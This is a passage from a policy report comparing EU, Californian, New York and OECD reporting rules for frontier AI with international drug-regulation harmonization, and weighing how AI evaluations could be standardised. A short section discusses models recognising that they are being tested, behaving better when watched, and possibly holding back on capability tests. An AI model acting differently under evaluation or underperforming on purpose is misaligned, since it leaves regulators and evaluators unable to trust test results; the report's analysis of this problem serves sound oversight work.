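Under the EU's AI Act, the basic duties of every company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe include preparing technical documentation for the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and information for companies that build the model into their own products, according to the law firm Kennedys. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary codes by the Washington think tank CSIS. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

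The Commission published the details in a Code of Practice in July 2025. Thirteen independent experts drafted it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including developers, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Signing is voluntary. The code's safety chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits a signatory to notify the AI Office of its framework and to supply a full model report by the time the model goes on the market. The signatory publishes summaries only if they are necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on new models by requesting information, demanding access to a model or recalling it, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

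California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a short transparency report with each new model. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and add summaries of their risk assessments to each report. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule.

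New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026. The amendments align it with California's law and give the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Developers will also have to file disclosures, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Illinois enacted a similar law in mid-2026 that also requires independent audits.

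The Hiroshima reporting framework, which grew out of Japan's G7 presidency in 2023, is voluntary. Organisations fill in a questionnaire about how they manage AI risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty-four had done so by late 2025, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP. More than 50 have pledged to use version 2.0, which the OECD launched in May 2026 (OECD, 2026). These include OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, the Paris transport operator and a preparatory school, a far wider range of organisations than the laws cover.

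The EU Code and SB 53 can be compared item by item:

| Document | Content | EU Code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Risk thresholds and matching safeguards | Yes | Yes |
| Framework | Internal responsibilities | Yes | Yes |
| Framework | How the developer will update it | Yes | Yes |
| Framework | Forecast of when models will reach the next risk tier | Yes | No |
| Framework | Use of national and international standards | Not listed | Yes |
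| Model report | Results of risk assessments | All relevant test results, with methods and sample outputs | Summary |
| Model report | Outside evaluators | Their reports, or the reason for using none | Extent of their involvement |
| Model report | Why the developer considers the risks acceptable | Detailed justification | Not listed |
| Model report | Development plans for the next six months | Outline | Not listed |
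| Model report | Release date, languages and a way to contact the developer | Not listed | Yes |

The EU and California frameworks overlap heavily, but their model reports differ because they have different readers. Developers give European officials a technical file, which they may redact only if national security law requires it. In California, they publish a summary and may remove trade secrets from it. The EU also covers more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. Across all nine texts, CSIS also found broad agreement on how developers should manage risks, but much less on which models and risks the rules should cover.

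### One document for several regimes

A developer can reuse much of its work. California accepts a system card as the transparency report if the card contains the required items. In Europe, a signatory can refer to material it has already sent to the AI Office or supply the model report through a public link.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) as a sample for a hypothetical developer. It draws mainly on the EU Code, and secondarily on SB 53 and on elements common to companies' existing policies. METR released an earlier version into the public domain in English, French and Chinese, warning that nobody had reviewed it for legal compliance. The sample suggests that one framework could cover both the EU Code and SB 53, but it is not evidence that companies use one.

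Model reports are harder to combine, because a developer that doesn't want to publish everything it tells the AI Office would need a full version for the office and a shorter one for the public. Both could come from the same assessment, much as a drug company reuses most of its application and rewrites the local module for each region.

### Which of the drug features are present

AI developers do not yet have a common format like the Common Technical Document. The laws list similar contents but let developers choose the headings and their order. The closest to a standard form are the OECD's questionnaire and the Model Documentation Form, a Word file that accompanies the Code's transparency chapter. The Code's safety chapter divides its model report into five groups of required information, which could easily become standard headings.

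AI clearly has the second feature, one product for many markets. A few companies offer largely the same models around the world, so they have reason to plan their assessments around the longest list of requirements, which is currently the EU's. The strictest drug regulator has a similar influence, though adding a page to a report costs far less than running another animal study.

Industry has also shaped the texts, though less formally than in ICH. Developers commented on drafts of the EU Code, but the drafts did not need their approval. CSIS describes a "coevolution" in which the same companies and experts influenced several sets of rules at once. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, publicly supported an earlier California bill before chairing one of the Code's working groups. Anthropic wrote its own proposal for legislators. California and New York dropped mandatory outside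 evaluation from their bills under industry pressure.

Much of the content of the first AI reporting rules came from existing company practice. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared companies' commitments with the Code's third draft, and CSIS interprets the results as showing a great deal of alignment. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* similarly finds that much of SB 53 codifies what major companies already claimed to do. These rules therefore preserve the industry's practices as of about 2025, including any that later prove unhelpful.

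These rules have spread by imitation. California's governor called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York and Illinois followed. Governments do not have to adopt the Code or SB 53 to gain a vote in an international body, and the Hiroshima framework's eligibility test applies to the organisations that report rather than to governments.

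The three states do encourage uniformity in a milder way. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that a developer may satisfy some state duties by following a federal standard that the state recognises as substantially equivalent or stricter. California and New York allow this only for incident reports, while Illinois also allows it for frameworks and audits. The clauses reduce duplicate work, but they could favour the existing template. If Congress replaced frameworks with a better kind of evidence, Illinois might not consider it equivalent, and developers would then have to provide both.

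Software and specialised staff are the least developed feature. Drug companies had to wait for suppliers to rebuild their filing software, whereas an AI model report is mostly ordinary text that a developer can rearrange in a word processor or with its own models. Reports would become harder to rearrange if regulators required structured data or built databases around particular fields.

As with drug guidelines, a developer that chooses a different route from the Code also has to justify it. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Even under that chapter, a signatory that departs from a listed security measure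 has to justify its substitute in the model report.

### Disclosure without approval

The most important difference from medicines is that most of these rules require disclosure but not a regulator's approval before a model is released. A developer in California can publish its report and release the model without any official reading the report first. The state can later seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company large enough to need a framework. A drug sponsor that leaves out a study can lose years of sales if a regulator then demands it.

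The EU is somewhere in between. Signatories may release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable under criteria from their own frameworks. They can submit the full report up to 15 business days late if they provide an interim report and the AI Office believes they are acting in good faith. However, a recall would be expensive, so developers have some reason to include whatever the AI Office seems to expect, even where they doubt its value. Lock-in is therefore more likely to start in the EU than in California.

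At present these rules do not meet the criteria for lock-in. A developer can change its testing on its own fairly easily, because it can add a test without permission, or drop one from its framework and publish the reason within 30 days under SB 53. There is also no clearly better format that anyone is failing to adopt, since regulators have had little time to learn which reports help them. However, California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a cautious company may avoid useful detail and write vague commitments that are hard to break.

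This could change if governments start approving models before release. According to CSIS, the White House briefly considered such a review in spring 2026, after Anthropic restricted the release of a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities, but the order it issued in June created only a voluntary scheme. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect many governments to want assurance about safety testing before they allow a release. Officials who needed an application form quickly would probably start from the existing model report. A developer that left something out would then risk a delayed launch, the same risk that keeps drug companies running doubtful studies.

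### Who can revise the template

SB 53 has a review clause, but it covers only who must comply. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The clause does not cover the ten topics that a framework must address or the contents of the transparency report. The recommendations have no effect until the Legislature passes a bill.

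The definitions need regular review. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted only three models above California's threshold in May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. If the estimates are right, a law meant for frontier models did not cover the leading models of several other companies. The EU's lower threshold may instead cover too many models. The chairs of the safety chapter wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but they warn that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. An annual review is a sensible response, provided that legislators act on its findings.

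The chairs also asked the Commission to set up a procedure for updating the Code, with regular reviews, perhaps every two years, and emergency changes in rare cases. The request is not binding. A two-year cycle would be very quick by ICH's standards, but developers would release many models between reviews. The Code partly compensates by requiring "state-of-the-art" methods instead of a fixed set of tests. Its recitals also recognise that a developer may find a more efficient way to achieve equal or better safety.

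New York's rulemaking power should make its requirements easier to change, since the department can act without a new statute, but it also makes them more likely to diverge from California's. The OECD has already replaced its questionnaire, less than 16 months after launching the first version and following a pilot with organisations from seven countries. That was easier because the framework is voluntary and nobody needs it to sell a product.

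Companies' own documents change more often than the rules that require them. California requires an annual review of each framework. In the EU, signatories normally update the report on their most capable models every six months and include a version number and a list of changes. These updates keep the information current, but a useless required item stays in the report until the rules change.

The review clauses will therefore probably work better for thresholds and individual reports than for the template. Even so, California and the EU can each amend their requirements alone, which drug regulators working through ICH cannot do.

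### What to take from the drug format

Rule-writers would do better to agree on the questions a report must answer before they design its layout. The draft quality headings for medicines seemed to favour one way of developing drugs. A report arranged around today's AI tests could soon have headings for tests that nobody finds useful. The EU requires developers to describe the conditions under which their safety justification would no longer hold. This is a better model because the requirement will still make sense when the tests change.

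Common templates also need version numbers and end dates, or companies may have to run two versions side by side for years, as they did with ICH's side-effect reports. The OECD numbers its questionnaire. Governments that share a template could go further by agreeing on a single date to stop accepting the old version and testing the new one well before then.

A common core with local annexes would let jurisdictions add requirements without redesigning the whole report. Illinois could use an annex for its audits, and the EU could use one for the wider social risks it covers. Other governments could see how a new requirement worked before adopting it. Developers would still have to complete every annex that applied to them, so each annex should have an end date too.

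Finally, regulators should publish which parts of the reports they use. ICH's surveys never covered this, but the AI Office will soon be able to track its own use. Signatories must supply at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so a report covering 30 tests would contain at least 150. If officials use the examples to catch mistakes, they should probably ask for more, and if nobody opens them, the requirement should be dropped. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish annual reports on safety incidents from January 2027 and could add a short list of the risk summaries that led it to act.

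### The case that fragmentation matters more

Many people who work on these laws would consider lock-in a distant problem. Reporting deadlines alone show how little governments have harmonized. Under the EU Code, a developer has up to 10 days to report that a model contributed to a person's death. California allows 15 days for a qualifying incident and 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. According to CSIS, New York's limit is 72 hours. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, found that these two laws still differ even though legislators deliberately aligned them.

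Missing information in reports may also be a bigger problem than standardisation. CSIS cites a 2025 safety index in which only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. California's Legislature found voluntary reporting inconsistent and insufficient. On this view, a somewhat rigid template would be an improvement, because readers could see what a company had left out. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

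The rules could still change abruptly. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) suggests that the three state laws could become a de facto national standard, but that federal action might override some of them. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress would do this for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The critics are right that fragmentation is the larger problem for now, but drug testing rules were also fragmented in the 1980s and became hard to change only after governments harmonized them. Singer and colleagues expect California's early choices about detail and scope to shape the state's approach for years. A national or international template would spread such choices much further, so its first version should include a process for replacing it.

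## Whether AI evaluations should be harmonized in the same way

Governments can agree on how to test AI models as well as on what developers must report. An AI evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do, so that officials and developers can judge its risks. Neither the EU Code nor the US state laws prescribe specific tests, so the bodies now working on common methods are fairly free to design their own.

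### Who is trying to agree on methods

The closest equivalent to ICH's regulators is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of government AI institutes that formed in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK AI Security Institute's post *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China is not a member. Developers attend some meetings but are not members, whereas the drug industry has membership in ICH.

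The network began by running tests together, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The second exercise checked how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third tested agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools, and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). Three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the cybersecurity part (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network*, 2025). AISI's list of participants names every member except the United States. Members use these exercises to improve their methods,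 and permission to release a model does not depend on the results.

Written agreement followed in 2026. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight areas of consensus from February, such as stating a test's purpose in advance and reporting how uncertain the result is. Participants could not agree on how flexible report templates should be. They also left open whether evaluators should start from a "risk model", a theory of how the ability they measure could lead to real harm. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), calls the consensus "preliminary" and promises to keep advocating for US interests.

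In July the network completed its first guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It covers only tests graded by software, mostly tests of capability. It leaves out agents, safeguards, how models tend to behave, and how much a model helps people carry out a dangerous task. The network plans to work on agents next. Starting with the easiest part is sensible, but NAAIMES warns that automated grading can lead evaluators to favor whatever a machine can score. If governments adopted this first guidance as their standard, they would harmonize convenient tests before more important ones.

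Developers have their own body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The forum's *Publications* lists ten issue briefs and five technical reports between January 2025 and July 2026. One of them, *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), describes a shortcut called a relative assessment. If a new model consistently scores lower on biology tests than a model the developer has already evaluated, the developer can draw conclusions about the new model's relative risk. In an August 2025 report on outside assessments, the forum said it wanted evaluation science to advance in parallel with longer-term standards.

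Those longer-term standards come mainly from ISO and IEC, two international bodies that set technical standards. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, interviewed 50 experts, using fairness in language models as their example. An ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months to develop. One interviewee thought a newcomer would need more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Efforts to include more people had slowed the process further, because new arrivals reopened questions that the group had almost settled. Interviewees said that OpenAI and several other leading developers were largely absent from the process.

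The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for the AI Act. A company that follows them is legally presumed to comply with the Act, so the standards will be voluntary in much the same sense as ICH guidelines. As of mid-2025, according to Roberts and Ziosi, the Europeans planned to adopt some ISO/IEC standards directly but had judged others inadequate for the Act.

The newest effort is the "Manchester Compact", which British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed in November 2026 and the UK wants to agree during its 2027 presidency of the G20. One of its four aims is to let independent experts check how developers manage risks. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office promises details of new international standards from AISI before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Britain is putting this agreement ahead of a domestic AI law, according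 to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that the effort needs both the US and China. ICH avoided a similar problem by starting with three regions and admitting others later. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) considered that route for AI, as well as including China from the start or opening membership to every country. Latecomers to ICH had to adopt texts they had not written, which China may be unwilling to do. A rival forum is already available. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), with contributors from Alibaba, Tencent and the University of Cambridge, calls for a system centred on the United Nations.

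### What AI proposals take from drug regulation

People who look to drug regulation as a precedent for AI nearly always focus on the FDA's power to approve products, and few if any discuss ICH. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), based on a literature review and interviews with 20 experts, recommends that developers get approval before putting a general-purpose model on the market, through a process that includes outside audits. Its main precedent is the FDA's regulation of high-risk medical devices, and it explicitly excludes international governance. The AI Now Institute's *The Food and Drug Administration* draws on the regulation of medicines instead.

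The Ada Lovelace Institute also describes weaknesses in the comparison. The FDA judges a device for a narrow use, while a general-purpose model has no single use to test. High compliance costs could favour large developers, and regulators would depend on industry for expertise. Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell were more doubtful in their 2024 paper *An FDA for AI?*. They argued that a simple version of drug approval would fit frontier AI poorly, partly because the product is hard to define and its possible harms are so uncertain, but they thought better testing methods could help.

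*Certified Safe* (2024) offers a more detailed plan, based mainly on how the US certifies aircraft. During training, the regulator lists the requirements a model must meet before release, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one. The proposal names the lack of reliable experiments as one of five major obstacles.

Supporters and sceptics of approval therefore both want better tests. That is a reason to improve the tests before making releases depend on them, since drug companies find it hard to drop a doubtful study.

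### Why AI tests age faster

The rat study could keep its form for decades because rats and tumours stayed much the same, but AI models keep changing. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, January 2025) introduced the exam of that name, a set of difficult questions from many academic fields, on which the best model then scored 8 per cent. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 74.2 per cent for a model using tools. The two scores are not strictly comparable because the conditions differed, but the rise is 66 points in 22 months. If ISO had begun a standard based on the exam the day it appeared, and needed 24 months to write it, the standard would still be unpublished.

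Evaluators call a test saturated when it no longer separates the best models from one another. A saturated test can still clear a small model, even when it is useless for the largest ones. If a model fails an easy test of laboratory knowledge after evaluators have seriously tried to get its best performance, it probably lacks more advanced knowledge too. Standard-setters should therefore consider which models a test still works for, as well as how old it is.

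An AI test also becomes less reliable if its questions or answers get into a model's training data, because the model may then score well without having the ability being tested. A single test used by every government would be especially likely to leak, since so many people would handle it. NAAIMES recommends keeping questions or answers private where possible. ICH did not face this problem because lab animals can't learn from a published protocol. AI institutes can publish their methods but must withhold much of the test material, which makes it harder for outsiders to check the work.

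Another difficulty is that models can recognise a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, November 2026). If a model behaves better when it notices a test, a good result reveals little about how it behaves in ordinary use. NAAIMES tells evaluators to report when a model says it recognises a test, but warns that a model may notice one without saying so.

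Harmonization could make it even easier for models to recognize when they are being tested. If every institute used the same format and the same invented scenarios, models would have more chances to learn what a test looks like. The danger is greatest for tests of behaviour. In a capability test, a model that solves a hard problem without cheating has shown that it can solve it, even if it noticed the test. A low score, however, might mean that the model held back.

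One large advantage of AI tests is that laboratories can replace them quickly. They can try out a new set of questions without running a two-year animal study. If governments keep using an outdated AI test for a decade, slow experiments will not be a good reason for the delay.

### Whether the tests predict harm

Neither kind of test has strong evidence behind it. ICH's prospective study measured how well experts could predict tumours in rats, not cancer in people, and results in rats and people can differ, as they did for the osteoporosis drug Forteo. Still, regulators have decades of rat data and receive reports of side effects once a medicine is on sale.

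An AI evaluation has the advantage of testing the product itself rather than an animal stand-in, but the conditions are artificial and there are several steps between a score and a harm. A high score on a test of questions about viruses suggests that the model has the knowledge. For harm to follow, the model must also be able to guide a beginner through practical work, and the beginner must have the intent, materials and patience to finish. Researchers can study how well the model guides beginners by comparing people who have the model with people who have only the internet. NAAIMES excludes these studies and the interpretation of results from its guidance.

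The last step is almost impossible to test, because catastrophic misuse is rare and nobody can run the experiment. Evidence on AI tests is therefore weaker than the evidence on the rat study, which was itself not especially good. Experts wrote their doubts into the 1997 cancer guideline, but the rat study remained the standard. Caveats in an AI standard may have just as little effect once developers and officials are used to a particular score.

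### The case for agreeing early

Delaying harmonization also has drawbacks. Drug regulators harmonized only after each had its own requirements to defend, but AI institutes are young enough to agree before they have much at stake.

One reason to harmonize AI evaluations is to avoid duplicated work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that developers would prefer some harmonization between government institutes. The savings would probably be smaller than in medicine, because repeating an AI test takes computing and staff time but no animals, and seldom delays a product for years. Giving several governments' testers secure access could still take a lot of work, especially in the weeks before a release.

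Comparable results are a better reason to harmonize AI evaluations. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examined the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. Each report gave useful details about its chemical and biological tests that the others left out. Readers need the same details about every model to judge which is most dangerous.

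Even with common methods, some scores will not be comparable. NAAIMES suggests, as a rule of thumb, that evaluators use 70 to 80 per cent of a test's questions to find the best way to prompt a model, and keep the rest for the final score. With a 500-question test, that leaves 100 to 150 questions for scoring. For a model that gets half of them right, 100 questions give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. Two institutes that followed the guidance but held back different questions could report 45 and 55 per cent for the same model.

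Early agreement could also set a minimum standard for countries with weak regulation. Australia adopts hundreds of foreign drug guidelines that it would struggle to write itself, and a country without an AI institute could use the network's guidance in the same way. The usual objection is that a developer that meets the minimum has little reason to do more. That objection is strong against a fixed list of tests but fairly weak against rules on good practice, because nobody is worse off if every evaluator keeps full logs and reports the margin of error.

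Roberts and Ziosi similarly conclude that the traditional standards bodies should handle well-established management and procedural questions and leave detailed test methods to faster groups, such as the government institutes. They found the links between the two kinds of group weak when they wrote. This division seems right, but it leaves open how the faster groups should avoid ICH's problems.

### Agreeing on the question and leaving the test open

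Governments could agree on which risks to assess and let the tests vary, much as ICH's reproductive toxicity guideline sets conditions for alternative methods without specifying one. They might ask, for example, whether a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. That question will still matter when today's tests are obsolete. *Certified Safe* describes a system of this kind, in which the regulator sets the requirement and the developer designs the experiment.

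The weakness is that developers could choose easy tests. They might also not know what a regulator will accept. The same uncertainty keeps drug companies running old studies.

Governments could reduce both problems by attaching minimum conditions to the question. A developer would have to show that its test is hard enough for the model, that the testers made a real effort to bring out the model's abilities, and that the result applies outside the laboratory. The EU Code already requires developers to show that their evaluations are valid and reproducible. An institute could also publish examples of acceptable tests, but it would have to replace them often to keep them from becoming the standard.

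### Running old and new tests side by side

When a better test appears, evaluators can run it alongside the old one for a while before switching. ICH's prospective rat study worked similarly, but AI evaluators could run both tests on the same model in far less time. To avoid the low participation that slowed ICH, governments could let only developers that took part in the comparison drop the old test later.

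Governments should set the criteria for switching to a new test before they try it. NAAIMES calls it good practice for researchers to fix their methods and aims before they collect data. Governments could likewise state in advance how many dangerous models a new test may miss and who will settle any disagreement between them about the results.

Agreement with the old test would be a poor criterion if the old test is unreliable, as the rabies vaccine test was. A more demanding comparison, such as a study with human participants, would be better, but it would be too expensive to repeat for every model.

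Frontier AI also offers few cases to learn from. Suppose a new test correctly flags ten out of ten models that a thorough study found dangerous. It could still miss up to 26 per cent of dangerous models (a one-sided 95 per cent confidence limit, treating the ten as a random sample). Flagging thirty out of thirty would lower the limit to about 10 per cent, but thirty such models may not exist, and versions of the same model hardly count as separate cases. Governments will have to switch tests on less evidence than drug regulators would like, or keep using tests they know are out of date.

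### How many governments must accept a new test

Sponsors could have skipped far more rat studies if they had needed only one regulator's agreement. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer could use a new test everywhere once any one competent institute had accepted it. New methods would spread quickly, and no single government could keep the others from adopting them.

It would also encourage developers to take every doubtful test to the most lenient institute. The exact number matters, as an example with invented figures shows. Five institutes decide independently, and each has an 80 per cent chance of accepting a good new test and a 10 per cent chance of accepting a bad one.

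| Institutes that must accept | Good test gets through | Bad test gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | More than 99.9% | 41% |
| Any two | 99% | 8% |
| Any three | 94% | 1% |
| All five | 33% | Less than 0.1% |

Requiring two or three institutes to agree on a test removes most of the bad tests and loses few of the good ones. Requiring unanimity, which ICH normally seeks, blocks two out of three good tests. Real institutes read the same research and miss some of the same problems, so a second institute's agreement adds less than the table suggests. For example, all the regulators misjudged the heart drug that later caused uterine cancers in rats.

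A government might reasonably refuse to be bound by others on a matter of national security. The rule is easier to accept if it covers only the choice of test and leaves each government to make its own decision about the model. Dissenting institutes should also publish their reasons. In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and others asked for something similar within companies: that developers bring in several independent evaluators and let them report where they disagree.

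### Expiry dates and quick updates

An expiry date would require somebody to justify keeping a test, whereas an ICH guideline stays in force by default. For AI, two years would be a generous limit, given what happened to Humanity's Last Exam. Governments could also have a test expire earlier if, for example, several developers' models come close to the maximum score.

Expiry can remove good tests too. If all ten members of the network had to agree to a renewal, and each was 95 per cent likely to, a useful test would survive only 60 per cent of the time. A majority should therefore be enough to renew. A test could also expire before anyone has a replacement. If governments have agreed on the risk question separately from the test, developers would still have to answer it in the meantime and justify the method they used.

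Smaller changes should not have to wait for an expiry date, and ICH already has a maintenance procedure for technical updates. But Roberts and Ziosi warn that ISO's fast-track routes get less scrutiny, could give companies too much influence, and are still slow by the standards of AI.

Governments and a technical group could divide the work of updating tests using the version numbers that NAAIMES recommends for test software. The first number changes when evaluators redesign a test, the second when they add or adjust something, and the third when they fix a bug. The technical group could make the two smaller kinds of change by itself, and governments would vote only on redesigns. Even a routine change of questions can unintentionally make a test easier, so the group should run each new version on a few older models with known scores and publish the difference before anyone relies on the results.
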